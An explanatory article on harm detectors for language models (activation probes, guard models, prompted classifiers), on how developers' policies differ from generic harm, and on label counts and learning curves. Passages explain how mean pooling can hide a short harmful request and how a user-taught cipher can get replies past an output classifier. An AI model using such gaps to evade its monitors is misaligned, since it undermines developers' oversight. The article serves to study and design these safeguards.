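# How many labels it takes to fit a developer's harm policy with probes and classifiers

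## Harm detectors, activation probes and written policies

A harm detector is a program that checks whether a user's message to a language model, or the model's reply, breaks a rule. AI companies run these detectors alongside their models because training a model to refuse bad requests does not reliably stop a determined user. When a detector flags a text, the company may block the reply, switch the user to a less capable model or send the conversation to a human reviewer.

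Developers disagree about what to block. One example is the question "How do I edit this game's memory so that my character never runs out of ammunition?" OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two models that classify text under whatever policy a developer supplies, describes a video-game forum that wants to find posts about cheating. That forum would block the question. Anthropic runs detectors for dangerous cybersecurity work on its Claude Fable 5 model. They are meant to stop malware and ransomware, but game modding and cheating are outside their scope, so they would allow Claude to answer. One company can also want two rules for the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model under two names, with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity for the vetted customers who get Mythos.

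A developer's policy line is the division it draws between content it permits and content it restricts. A detector learns this line from examples, each labeled "restricted" or "permitted". Older practice suggests that this takes many labels. OpenAI describes people curating thousands of examples by hand for a traditional safety classifier, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained detectors for one topic, biological weapons, on about 70,000 prompts. Two forum moderators could label fifty posts in an afternoon, but they are not going to label 70,000. Whether fifty labels could be enough depends a good deal on the kind of detector.

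### Linear probes

A language model splits the ammunition question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token, called an activation. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) reports that each of these vectors has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters. The model uses the activations to predict the next token, then normally discards them. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input, so most of the computation is already done when the probe runs.

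A linear probe is the simplest kind. The developer picks a layer, combines the tokens' activations into one vector h, and computes

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h. The product w·h is the sum of the entries, each multiplied by its weight. Adding b shifts this total up or down, and σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. If w·h + b is 2 for the ammunition question, the score is 0.88.

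Training adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty, which is −log(score) for a restricted example and −log(1 − score) for a permitted one. The forum labels the ammunition question "restricted", so a score of 0.88 gives its probe a penalty of only 0.13. Labels based on Anthropic's cybersecurity list would mark the question "permitted", so the same score would give a penalty of 2.13, and training would push the weights the other way. The policy affects training only through the labels. For a probe on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, training fits 4,097 numbers (4,096 weights and b) to the labels and leaves the language model itself unchanged.

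Requests vary in length, but the probe needs a single vector or a single score, so the tokens have to be combined, a step called pooling. The obvious method is to take the mean over all tokens, but this can hide a short harmful passage in a long message. Suppose the ammunition question takes up 20 tokens of a 1,000-token message about the game's graphics. If w·h + b is 3 on each token of the question and −3 on every other token, the mean is −2.88 and the score is 0.05, so the probe misses the question. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore also tried scoring each token separately, keeping a running average of the scores that gives half its weight to the newest token, and taking the highest value that the average reaches. In the example message, that average passes 0.9 within five tokens of the question's start. In their tests, the mean-pooled probe did worse than the smallest separate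 classifier they trained, while the running-average probe performed between classifiers that used 2% and 9% as much computation as the guarded model. Another option is to take only the last token's activation, sometimes after appending a question about whether the text is harmful.

Some other design choices change how many numbers the probe has to learn. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use a layer from the middle of the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, join the activations from every layer, which multiplies the number of weights by the number of layers. Khatri and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a six-layer neural network. They report 12.6 million parameters, though the layer widths they list give closer to 13.9 million. Either way, the probe is no longer linear, and it has to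 learn over three thousand times as many numbers from labels.

All these designs are attractive because they need little computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the same task, while using roughly a millionth of the computation.

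### Fine-tuned classifiers

A fine-tuned classifier is a separate language model, usually smaller than the one it guards, that a developer has trained further to output verdicts. It receives the ammunition question as ordinary text. In the version that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues built, a fixed phrase follows the question, and the model completes the phrase with "harmful" or "not". The probability the model assigns to the word "harmful" can serve as the score.

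Training a guard model on the labels can change every weight in its network. The open guard models that Khatri and colleagues compare with their probe mostly have seven or eight billion parameters, nearly two million times as many as a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B. A halfway option is to retrain only the last layer of the guarded model and share its other layers. In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, that still means training around 200 million parameters. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that one retrained layer of their largest model did about as well as a separate classifier that used a quarter of that model's computation.

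The number of labels required depends on how cleanly the starting representation already separates the two sides of the line, so it can't be read off these parameter counts. A fine-tuned classifier starts from weights that already encode a great deal about language, and training may need to change them only slightly. A linear probe with 4,097 free parameters can usually fit fifty labels perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of which are useless on new posts.

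As OpenAI points out, a traditional classifier doesn't take the policy text as input, so it has to learn the policy from whatever the restricted examples have in common. The same is true of a probe. If the forum decides next month that cheating in single-player games is fine, someone has to relabel the affected posts and train again. A developer can avoid the human labelling by having a language model write the examples from a written list of restricted and permitted content (a constitution), as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did for their 70,000 prompts. The developer still has to retrain when the policy changes.

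### Prompted classifiers

To use a prompted classifier, the developer writes the rule in the prompt: "Flag any post that asks for or explains a way to cheat in a video game." The ammunition question comes after the rule, and the model returns a verdict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models also write out their reasoning. The forum can permit single-player cheats by editing the rule.

The model's parameters are not fitted to the forum's labels. It comes in two sizes, with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters by OpenAI's figures, and is based on an internal tool that did require labels. OpenAI began that tool by rewarding a model for matching human experts' judgments on policy-labelling tasks. But OpenAI paid for those labels once, and they did not concern the forum's rule. The forum would still want some labelled posts of its own to check whether the model applies the rule as its moderators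 would.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, add a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, and Claude then rates the safety of the conversation. Anthropic has used a variant of this method since June 2026. On Claude Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flags, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement between two detectors, so it could miss mistakes that they share.

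Running a second large model on every message is expensive, so developers often use one only for hard cases. In one setup that Kramár and colleagues tested, a probe decides the requests it scores very high or very low and passes the rest to a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. The pair made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

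To turn scores into decisions, the developer picks a threshold and flags every input that scores above it. The detection rate is the share of restricted inputs that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of permitted inputs that it flags. Suppose the forum tests its detector on 100 restricted posts and 10,000 permitted ones. The numbers are invented, and the last two columns give the rates when the threshold is set at the lowest score in each row.

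| Score | Restricted posts | Permitted posts | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1.00 | 20 | 10 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 50 | 90 | 70% | 1% |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 20 | 400 | 90% | 5% |
| 0.20 to 0.50 | 8 | 1,500 | 98% | 20% |
| 0.00 to 0.20 | 2 | 8,000 | 100% | 100% |

A threshold of 0.50 catches 90 of the 100 restricted posts but also flags 500 permitted ones. Even at 0.80, the detector flags more permitted posts (100) than restricted ones (70). Permitted traffic so outnumbers restricted traffic on most services that a developer who blocks automatically needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% or lower. In this table, that requires a threshold of 0.95, at which the detector misses four in five restricted posts.

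Researchers often report AUROC, a single number that doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen restricted input scores above a randomly chosen permitted one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The forum's detector has an AUROC of 0.969, counting two posts in the same row as a tie worth half, yet it catches only 20% of restricted posts at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If the 20 restricted posts in the top row moved down to the second, detection at that rate would drop to zero, while AUROC would fall only to 0.968. AUROC changes so little because it averages over every possible threshold, and a developer could accept only a small fraction of them.

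Cunningham, Peng and colleagues avoid ordinary AUROC for this reason. They plot the false-alarm rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, so the stretch from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the stretch from 1% to 10%. An AUROC computed without a similar adjustment is weak evidence of whether anyone could deploy the detector.

A false-alarm rate also depends on which permitted inputs the test includes. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Everyday traffic contains far fewer of those prompts, but filters can flag ordinary questions too. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" set off Claude Fable 5's filters when the model came out in June 2026. Some false alarms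 are deliberate. Anthropic says it blocks a "safety margin" of benign and low-risk requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made that margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

### How probes came to guard language models

Kramár and colleagues trace the linear probe to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who trained small classifiers on a neural network's intermediate layers to understand what those layers represent. Harm detection developed separately from probing, as part of content moderation. OpenAI offered developers a moderation classifier trained on curated examples, and in 2022 it released a moderation test set and a research paper. Guard models such as Llama Guard followed from 2023 onwards. They are language models fine-tuned to screen the prompts and replies of other language models.

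Anthropic combined the two lines of work to reduce computation. Its first Constitutional Classifiers, which were fine-tuned models, added 23% to computation in 2025 and refused 0.38% of production traffic, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues. Their replacement screens exchanges with a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations and passes some on to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. In a trial on live traffic from December 2025 to January 2026, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, including both correct and mistaken flags.

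By late 2026, probes are standard at the largest developers. Google DeepMind has deployed them in Gemini against cyberattack requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6, on top of trained refusals, other safety classifiers and offline detection.

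## How a developer's policy line differs from harm in general

A detector trained on a broad safety dataset would probably not flag the ammunition question, since cheating at a video game does little harm. But the forum's moderators want it flagged, so by their labels the detector is wrong about this post, even if it is good at recognising harm.

It helps to write the two standards as functions. P, the policy line, takes an input x (a prompt, a reply or a whole exchange) and returns 1 if the developer restricts it and 0 if the developer permits it. G, generic harm, returns 1 if a broad safety dataset or a safety-trained model treats x as harmful, with no particular developer's rules in view, and 0 otherwise. The disagreement set is

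D = {x : P(x) ≠ G(x)}.

D contains the harmful inputs that the developer permits and the harmless inputs that it restricts. A detector that copied G perfectly would wrongly flag all of those harmful inputs and wrongly allow all of those harmless ones. It would be right about everything outside D.

Every safety dataset and every safety-trained model has its own version of generic harm (G), and these versions conflict. Anyone who measures generic harm is therefore measuring how one dataset or model classifies harm.

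### Four kinds of difference

The simplest difference is a stricter or looser threshold. Suppose every input has a harm score s(x), and G(x) = 1 when s(x) is at least t. If a developer keeps the scores but chooses another threshold, D holds only borderline inputs, those that score between the two thresholds. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the platform X, which allows consensual adult content if it is labelled, while some Reddit communities want posts fit for a general audience.

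A developer can also restrict one domain and ignore the rest, so that P(x) = 1 only if x is both harmful and on the topic. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, built two artificial annotators along these lines. They created "Alice" by telling GPT-4o to treat weapons content as safe, then made "Bob", which treats drug content as safe. Instructions for building a gun are in Alice's disagreement set because they are clearly harmful but Alice labels them safe.

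Some policies make exceptions by context or user. Writing about Roblox, an online games platform, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* that talk about dating may be fine in a product for adults and unacceptable in one for children. Anthropic similarly loosens its safeguards for vetted Mythos customers. P then depends on who is asking as well as on x. A detector that reads only the text can't apply such a rule, however many labels it is trained on, because the same message needs different verdicts for different users.

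Finally, a developer can add rules that have little to do with harm. Roblox's 25 categories include spam, asking for tips, political figures and directing users to other platforms. Of the 892 violations in the test set that Nandwana and colleagues released, 81 concern political figures and 67 direct users elsewhere, together about one in six. Roblox may well have safety reasons for keeping children on its own platform, but an invitation to chat on another site contains very little that a harm detector could use.

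Real policies differ from harm in general in several ways at once. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that lets a developer use a subset of its default categories, narrow or widen them, or add rules for a new domain.

### Anthropic's chemical-weapons constitution

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) includes the policy behind one of Anthropic's detectors, which a language model used to generate the training examples. The restricted list centres on Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It covers acquiring, producing and formulating them (as an aerosol, for example) and turning them into weapons. It also covers evading export controls and supplier screening for both Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals. Two further entries restrict data on how to access chemical laboratories and on when and where chemical research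 takes place.

The list of content to treat as harmless is longer and odder. Much of it is unsurprising, such as the chemistry of fireworks, gardening advice and making a sandwich, but one column, headed "Harmful non-chemistry", includes creating a bomb, creating a ransomware attack, counterfeiting money and planning a school shooting.

Anthropic considers school shootings harmful, but they are on the list of topics this one detector should ignore. Claude, the model the detector guards, is itself trained to refuse requests for help with them. The detector's narrower purpose is to stop a non-expert from extracting, step by step, the detailed help needed for a weapon of mass destruction. Making it cover more topics would cause more false alarms.

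Another reason comes from how classifiers learn. Suppose every restricted training example were about nerve agents and every permitted one about gardening. P and G would then agree on all the training data, and a classifier could fit the labels perfectly by learning to recognise harm. Bombs and ransomware are in D, so training examples about them penalise that solution. Sharma and colleagues mention explosives as a case where the two standards differ, since a safety-trained model may treat all discussion of explosives as harmful, while the constitution restricts explosives only when they are connected with chemical weapons.

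Other harmless entries reuse wording from the restricted ones. The restricted list mentions purification, scaling up production and developing release systems for a weapon. The harmless list includes purification of natural gas, scaling up agricultural production and developing release systems for a computer program. A classifier that had learned to react to the phrase "scaling up production" might confuse these with chemical weapons, though a person would not. Data on accessing chemical laboratories is restricted, but "accessing a college laboratory" is harmless, so a question about getting into a college chemistry lab seems to fall under both. The harmless list also includes "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons", which sets a threshold on detail inside the restricted domain.

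Sharma and colleagues put the rule about ciphers in the prompt that surrounds each conversation given to the input classifier, not in either list. They instruct the classifier to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher, a new language or some other encryption, regardless of what the coded text contains. They also instruct it to flag completely unintelligible dialogue.

Anthropic used an input classifier and an output classifier, and the output classifier reads Claude's replies without the user's messages. A user could teach Claude a substitution cipher and ask for the answer in code, and the output classifier would then receive only gibberish. The input classifier can flag the conversation earlier, while the user is still explaining the cipher, but it also flags harmless messages, such as a child showing Claude a secret alphabet.

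### What a perfect harm detector would score

Suppose a developer with this policy receives 10,000 exchanges, divided as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Exchanges | Number | Generic harm (G) | Policy line (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 20 | Harmful | Restricted |
| Other harmful topics | 280 | Harmful | Permitted |
| Teaching a cipher | 30 | Harmless | Restricted |
| Everything else | 9,670 | Harmless | Permitted |

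A perfect detector of generic harm flags 300 exchanges, but only 20 of them (6.7%) are restricted under the developer's policy. It therefore detects 40% of the 50 restricted exchanges. It also flags 280 of the 9,950 permitted exchanges, a false-alarm rate of 2.8%, which is about 28 times the 0.1% that automatic blocking tends to require.

The disagreement set has 310 members, so G and P agree on 96.9% of the traffic. A detector that never flags anything does better, agreeing with P on 99.5%. Moving the harm detector's threshold doesn't solve the problem. Cipher lessons are about as harmless as ordinary conversation, so a threshold low enough to catch them would flag most ordinary conversation as well.

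Suppose the developer tests the same detector on only the 20 chemical-weapons exchanges and the 9,670 ordinary ones. It gets every one right, because all its mistakes lie in D. A test with no inputs from D can't distinguish a detector that has learned the policy from one that has learned generic harm. Many impressive results in this field are open to the same doubt, because they come from tests that contrast plainly harmful requests with plainly innocent ones.

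### How much real standards disagree

The published category lists differ in length and in how they divide harmful content. Meta's first Llama Guard used six categories, and later versions adopted a list of 13 hazards from the industry consortium MLCommons, according to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026). Google's Model Armor has categories for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. OpenAI's moderation categories are finer. For instance, they separate threats from other harassment, and instructions for self-harm from statements of intent.

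*Lost in Localization* (2025) matched the categories of 11 guardrails to those of its own benchmark, which grades several kinds of content at two levels of seriousness. OpenAI's "sexual" category covers both levels, while Google's "sexually explicit" covers only the more serious one. For misconduct, Google's "dangerous content" covers both levels and OpenAI's "illicit" covers only the more serious one, so neither company is stricter on both kinds of content. These matches are based on category descriptions, and the products may flag different content in practice.

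Developers' usage policies, which bind customers and cover more than any one detector, also vary. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) derived 314 risk categories from government regulations and 16 policies from nine developers. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) recorded which of 127 prohibited uses each developer listed. Anthropic's list had a correlation below 0.6 with those of Amazon, Meta, Mistral and three others whose models Amazon's cloud service also distributes. Anthropic's list is among the longest, which explains part of the difference. Both comparisons are two years old.

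Differences in labelling show up when the same guard model is tested on several datasets. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives F1 scores for existing guards on prompts. F1 combines the detection rate with precision (the share of flags that are correct), and a perfect score is 100.

| Guard model | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | Aegis | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 79.5 | 53.8 | 71.5 | 76.4 |
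| WildGuard (7B) | 72.1 | 70.8 | 89.4 | 88.9 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 82.1 | 69.4 | 70.3 | 54.2 |

ShieldGemma, a Google model, scores 10 points higher than WildGuard on OpenAI's dataset but 19 points lower on Nvidia's Aegis. It also scores 35 points lower on WildGuardTest, but WildGuard has an advantage there because its developers also made the test. The Qwen team attributes the differences to inconsistent policies and observes that WildGuard is too strict for OpenAI's labels. The datasets also contain different kinds of text, so policy probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

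Giving a guard model the developer's rules doesn't always override its training. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) applied Bluesky's moderation policy and found that Llama Guard often allowed insults and nudity that the policy explicitly covers. Llama 4, a general-purpose model from the same family, followed the policy more closely on rude posts.

Annotators disagree even about the same text. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, merged nine safety datasets and had three commercial language models relabel all 32,460 items using one list of 15 categories. The models disagreed on 12,327 items (38%). This figure overstates disagreement about harm itself, because it includes cases where models answered "unsafe" but chose different categories. Oesterling and colleagues found that when language models chose only between safe and unsafe,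 pairs of models differed on 10% to 20% of responses from BeaverTails, a popular safety dataset.

Human raters also disagree with each other. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), two annotators judged 300 responses to Bengali prompts. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.586, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a four-way scale, kappa fell to 0.286. Some disagreement of this kind is rater error. In a set of 350 conversations, Oesterling and colleagues found raters who marked a safe reply as unsafe because the user's message was harmful, although the task was to judge the reply. If a developer's own moderators disagree this much, its policy line is unsettled, and collecting more labels from them won't settle it.

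### Is harm one scale with a movable threshold?

Harm could still be a single natural concept. People and policies would then rank content in roughly the same order, from harmless to terrible, but differ over where to draw the line between allowed and prohibited content. If so, a developer could take any good harm score and use a few dozen labels to choose one number, the threshold.

Qwen3Guard has a middle verdict, "controversial", that the developer can count as either safe or unsafe. Counting it as safe raises the 8B model's F1 on OpenAI's dataset from 68.8 to 81.3 and lowers it on Aegis from 91.4 to 76.0, so a single adjustable threshold accounts for much of the difference between the two datasets. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts, chosen to favour borderline cases. Features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variance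 in ratings, and the raters' own traits, taken singly, explained about 2%. Raters also weighed kinds of harm differently, but these effects were tiny. For example, those who leaned towards authority and power gave more weight to sexual content and less to harm to children.

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, looked for a single concept of harm inside a model. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B for 55 kinds of harm, from employment scams to weapons, and compared the probes' weights. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation in those weights. This is weaker evidence for a single concept than it looks, because each probe was trained on only ten harmful prompts from one dataset and ten harmless prompts from another, Alpaca. Every probe could therefore exploit the same difference in style between the two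 sources. The words that most strongly triggered one weapons probe included "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the". The probes also didn't have to distinguish one kind of harm from another, as a classifier for a chemical weapons policy must.

A fairer test varies only the strictness. Ding and colleagues had annotators grade content on five levels of severity, then scored guard models against a strict, a moderate and a loose cut-off, using each guard's best threshold for each cut-off. On prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 fell from 83.0 under the strict rule to 67.1 under the loose one, and WildGuard's fell from 78.8 to 59.2. Some of that drop is expected, because F1 tends to fall as restricted items get rarer, and half the items are restricted under the strict rule but only a quarter under the loose one. Llama Guard 3's strict score of 66.7 is what a detector would get by flagging everything, so its scores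 apparently didn't help separate mild harm from none. Ding and colleagues' own model, trained to predict severity, fell much less, from 84.0 to 78.3. A model does seem able to learn a single severity scale, but training a guard on yes-or-no labels doesn't necessarily produce one.

On the movable-threshold view, two guards share a scale and differ only in threshold, so the stricter guard should flag everything the laxer one flags, plus some more. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that answer from retrieved documents, Llama Guard flagged 14% of answers, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. At these rates, nested flags would give kappas of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. The measured kappas were 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that include ShieldGemma. Random mistakes would also lower kappa, but they wouldn't explain why each guard was more sensitive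 to particular kinds of harm. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports kappas below 0.20 for most pairs of four harm classifiers. That is weaker evidence, because some of those classifiers score toxic language and others judge whether a model complied with a harmful request.

Anthropic's constitution is the clearest example of a policy that no threshold on a sensible scale of harm can reproduce. It permits planning a school shooting but restricts data on when and where chemical research takes place, though any sensible scale would rank the school shooting as more harmful. Nor can thresholds on a single scale reproduce both Alice's and Bob's policies, since Alice restricts drugs and permits weapons while Bob does the reverse.

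A weaker version of the view is still defensible. A policy might combine a shared concept of harm with a topic, so that the detector has to learn only the topic. In the invented traffic above, a detector that flagged exchanges that were both harmful and about chemical weapons would flag 20, all correctly. It would still miss the 30 cipher lessons, which the developer would have to teach it separately.

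## Counting labels and measuring how fast a classifier learns

Before the forum's moderators can work out how many labels their cheating detector needs, they have to choose a test, set a passing score and decide what counts as one label. The detector needs far fewer labels to pass a test that mixes cheating posts with recipes than one that mixes them with honest advice about the same games.

In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) fine-tuned small language models on eight tasks and recorded how many labels they needed to outperform larger, general models. The average was about 100, but the number varied widely by task. To beat a model given only a prompt, the small models needed 30 labels for sorting requests by intent and 4,250 for answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. The number also depended on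 how the larger model was set up. For judging whether a text is positive or negative, the small models needed 350 labels to beat a model given only a prompt, 9,000 to beat one with labelled examples in its prompt, and 20,000 to beat a fine-tuned model that also received written instructions. The 350 rose to 900 when the lead had to exceed the variation between repeated runs. All four tasks with two possible answers took at least 350 labels, which suggests that harm detectors, which also choose between two answers, may also need hundreds.

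### What counts as a label

A label is one verdict, "restricted" or "permitted", on one example. The most informative labels come from experts, people who know what the developer intended by the rule. The forum's two moderators are experts on cheating posts and can label fifty an afternoon. An expert on a chemical-weapons policy may need a chemistry degree and costs more.

Crowd workers are cheaper than experts, but they know the rule only from written instructions. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) compared the two groups on two ad-safety tasks at Google. Experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one. Crowd workers agreed with the experts at 0.59 and 0.41.

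Supervision adds to the price of crowd labels. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI ran regular sessions on borderline cases and rewrote its labeling instructions afterwards. In each category, its auditors checked ten samples that annotators had marked as undesired and ten that the model scored above 50%, because nearly all the labels in a random sample would have been for harmless text that nobody disputes.

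A language model can also give the verdicts, and the developer pays only for the computation. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) had GPT-5-Nano label about 28,000 exchanges under a deployer's policy, and its verdicts matched the human labels in two datasets at kappas of 0.84 and 0.77. In *Lost in Localization*, three models matched the consensus of human annotators at 0.68 to 0.72 on text in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. These figures equal or exceed those for Google's crowd workers, but they come from different tasks. The policy given to GPT-5-Nano also combined a baseline definition of harm with the deployer's own clause about replies that commit to helping. Agreement with the datasets' own labels is mostly evidence that the model recognises generic harm, and only weak evidence that it labels the disagreement set correctly, where the developer most needs correct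 verdicts.

For a synthetic example, a language model also writes the text, and the label comes from the instruction ("write a post that asks for a cheat"). The label is wrong whenever the model doesn't follow the instruction, and the text may not resemble real traffic. In early work at OpenAI, Markov and colleagues added 69,000 curated synthetic examples, many of them matched pairs that put a group of people and a harmless object into the same insulting sentence. The area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551. Performance fell when they instead mixed in twice as much uncurated synthetic text as they had real labelled data.

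In-context examples are labelled examples that the developer puts in a classifier's prompt. They need no training, so they are quick to change. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that retrieves relevant examples for each ad and can enforce a rule against a new kind of violation within days. However, the classifier has to process the examples again with every message, and twenty examples of 100 tokens each add 2,000 tokens each time.

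One sentence of the policy can replace many labels. "Ransomware is outside this detector's scope" decides every ransomware request at once, if the classifier can read and apply it. Le Scao and Rush (2021) measured this effect for a much simpler kind of text in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* They fine-tuned one model on the bare inputs and another on inputs with a short question added, such as "Based on the previous passage" followed by the query and a blank to fill in. The added wording was worth about 3,500 labels on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and about 750 on yes-or-no questions. On a task about word meanings it was worth minus 424, so the model did better without it. A real policy contains much more information than these questions did, and current models follow instructions far better than the 355-million-parameter model in the experiment.

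### The shape of a learning curve

A learning curve plots a classifier's error on a test against the number of training labels, n. The usual formula is

error(n) = c + a·n^(−b).

The constant c is the error that remains no matter how many labels the developer buys. It includes mistakes in the test's own labels, cases that nobody could decide from the text alone, and distinctions that this type of classifier can't represent. The rest, a·n^(−b), is the error that more labels can remove, where a sets its size and b sets how fast it shrinks.

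To halve the removable error, a developer must multiply the number of labels by 2^(1/b). *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) gives 1 and 0.5 as typical values of b for models of fixed size, which correspond to factors of 2 and 4. The error can fall much more slowly for large neural networks trained from scratch. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) cites a study of translation, speech, language and image models in which b ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. Halving the removable error takes about 7 times as many labels when b is 0.35 and about 20,000 times as many when b is 0.07.

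Developers often plot error against the number of labels, n, on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and extend it to estimate how much another thousand labels would reduce error. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) points out that the line is straight only if c, the error that remains however many labels are added, is zero. Otherwise the curve flattens, and the extra labels reduce error less than the line predicts.

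The power law is a common fit, but other curves sometimes fit better. In one study that Viering and Loog review, an exponential curve fitted best on 64 datasets and the power law on 13. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives a simple reason why both occur. Suppose a policy covers K kinds of case, and the classifier learns each kind from one example. If all kinds are equally common, the share it hasn't learned after n random labels is about e^(−n/K). With 25 kinds, that is 2% after 100 labels. If a few kinds are very common and the rest increasingly rare, the share falls as a power law instead, because most labels go to kinds the classifier has already learned. Policies with many rarely broken rules are closer to this second case.

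A learning curve also describes an average over many possible training sets. Pecher and colleagues estimated their averages by repeating each fine-tuning experiment 100 times. The forum has only one set of fifty posts, so its detector may do much better or worse than the curve suggests.

### Label savings depend on the target

Method A's label savings over method B are the number of labels B needs to reach a given error, divided by the number A needs to reach the same error. Savings of 5 mean that A needs a fifth of the labels. From the formula, a method reaches error e after

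n = (a / (e − c))^(1/b)

labels, provided that e is greater than c.

Suppose the forum compares a probe, whose error is 0.04 + 0.4·n^(−0.5), with a fine-tuned classifier, whose error is 0.01 + 1.4·n^(−0.5) (both formulas use invented numbers). The probe has lower error with few labels, but its permanent error is higher.

| Target error | Labels for the probe | Labels for the classifier | Probe's label savings |
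|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 25 | 162 | 6.5 |
| 8% | 100 | 400 | 4.0 |
| 6% | 400 | 784 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 1,600 | 1,225 | 0.8 |
| 4% | Never | 2,178 | None |

The probe needs a quarter as many labels as the classifier to reach a target of 8%, but the curves cross at about 1,100 labels, after which the classifier is ahead. A researcher who stopped at 100 labels would miss this. Such crossings are common. Viering and Loog describe a comparison of logistic regression and decision trees in which the curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with logistic regression better on small samples and trees better on large ones. Logistic regression is the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, while decision trees can fit more complicated boundaries.

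Le Scao and Rush use a difference instead of a ratio. They measure the horizontal gap between two curves and average it over the range of accuracies that both methods reach. Their figure of 3,500 labels is therefore an average over easy and hard accuracy targets, and the gap at any one target could be larger or smaller.

A developer who blocks automatically targets an unusually low false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, so label savings measured at 90% accuracy may not apply. The label count should also include the labels needed to verify the threshold, which can outnumber the training labels.

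### Why a known direction needs few labels

If a model already computes a good harm score and the developer's policy differs only in strictness, training only has to find one number, the threshold. Training a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B means finding 4,097 numbers, which are 4,096 weights and an offset. Learning theory relates these counts to the number of labels needed through the VC dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of examples that a type of classifier can label in every possible way. A threshold on a fixed score can restrict or permit any single post, but given two posts, it can't restrict the lower-scoring one and permit the other, so its d is 1. A linear classifier with k weights and an offset has a d of k + 1.

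*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) states the standard results. If some classifier of the chosen type fits the labels perfectly, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of d/ε random labels. If none does, getting within ε of the lowest error possible for that type can take on the order of d/ε². For clean labels, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives upper and lower bounds that are both proportional to d, so in the worst case no algorithm can avoid the dependence on d. For an ε of 5%, ignoring constants, the orders are as follows.

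| What training must find | d | Clean labels (d/ε) | Noisy labels (d/ε²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold on a known score | 1 | 20 | 400 |
| Weights for five known features, and an offset | 6 | 120 | 2,400 |
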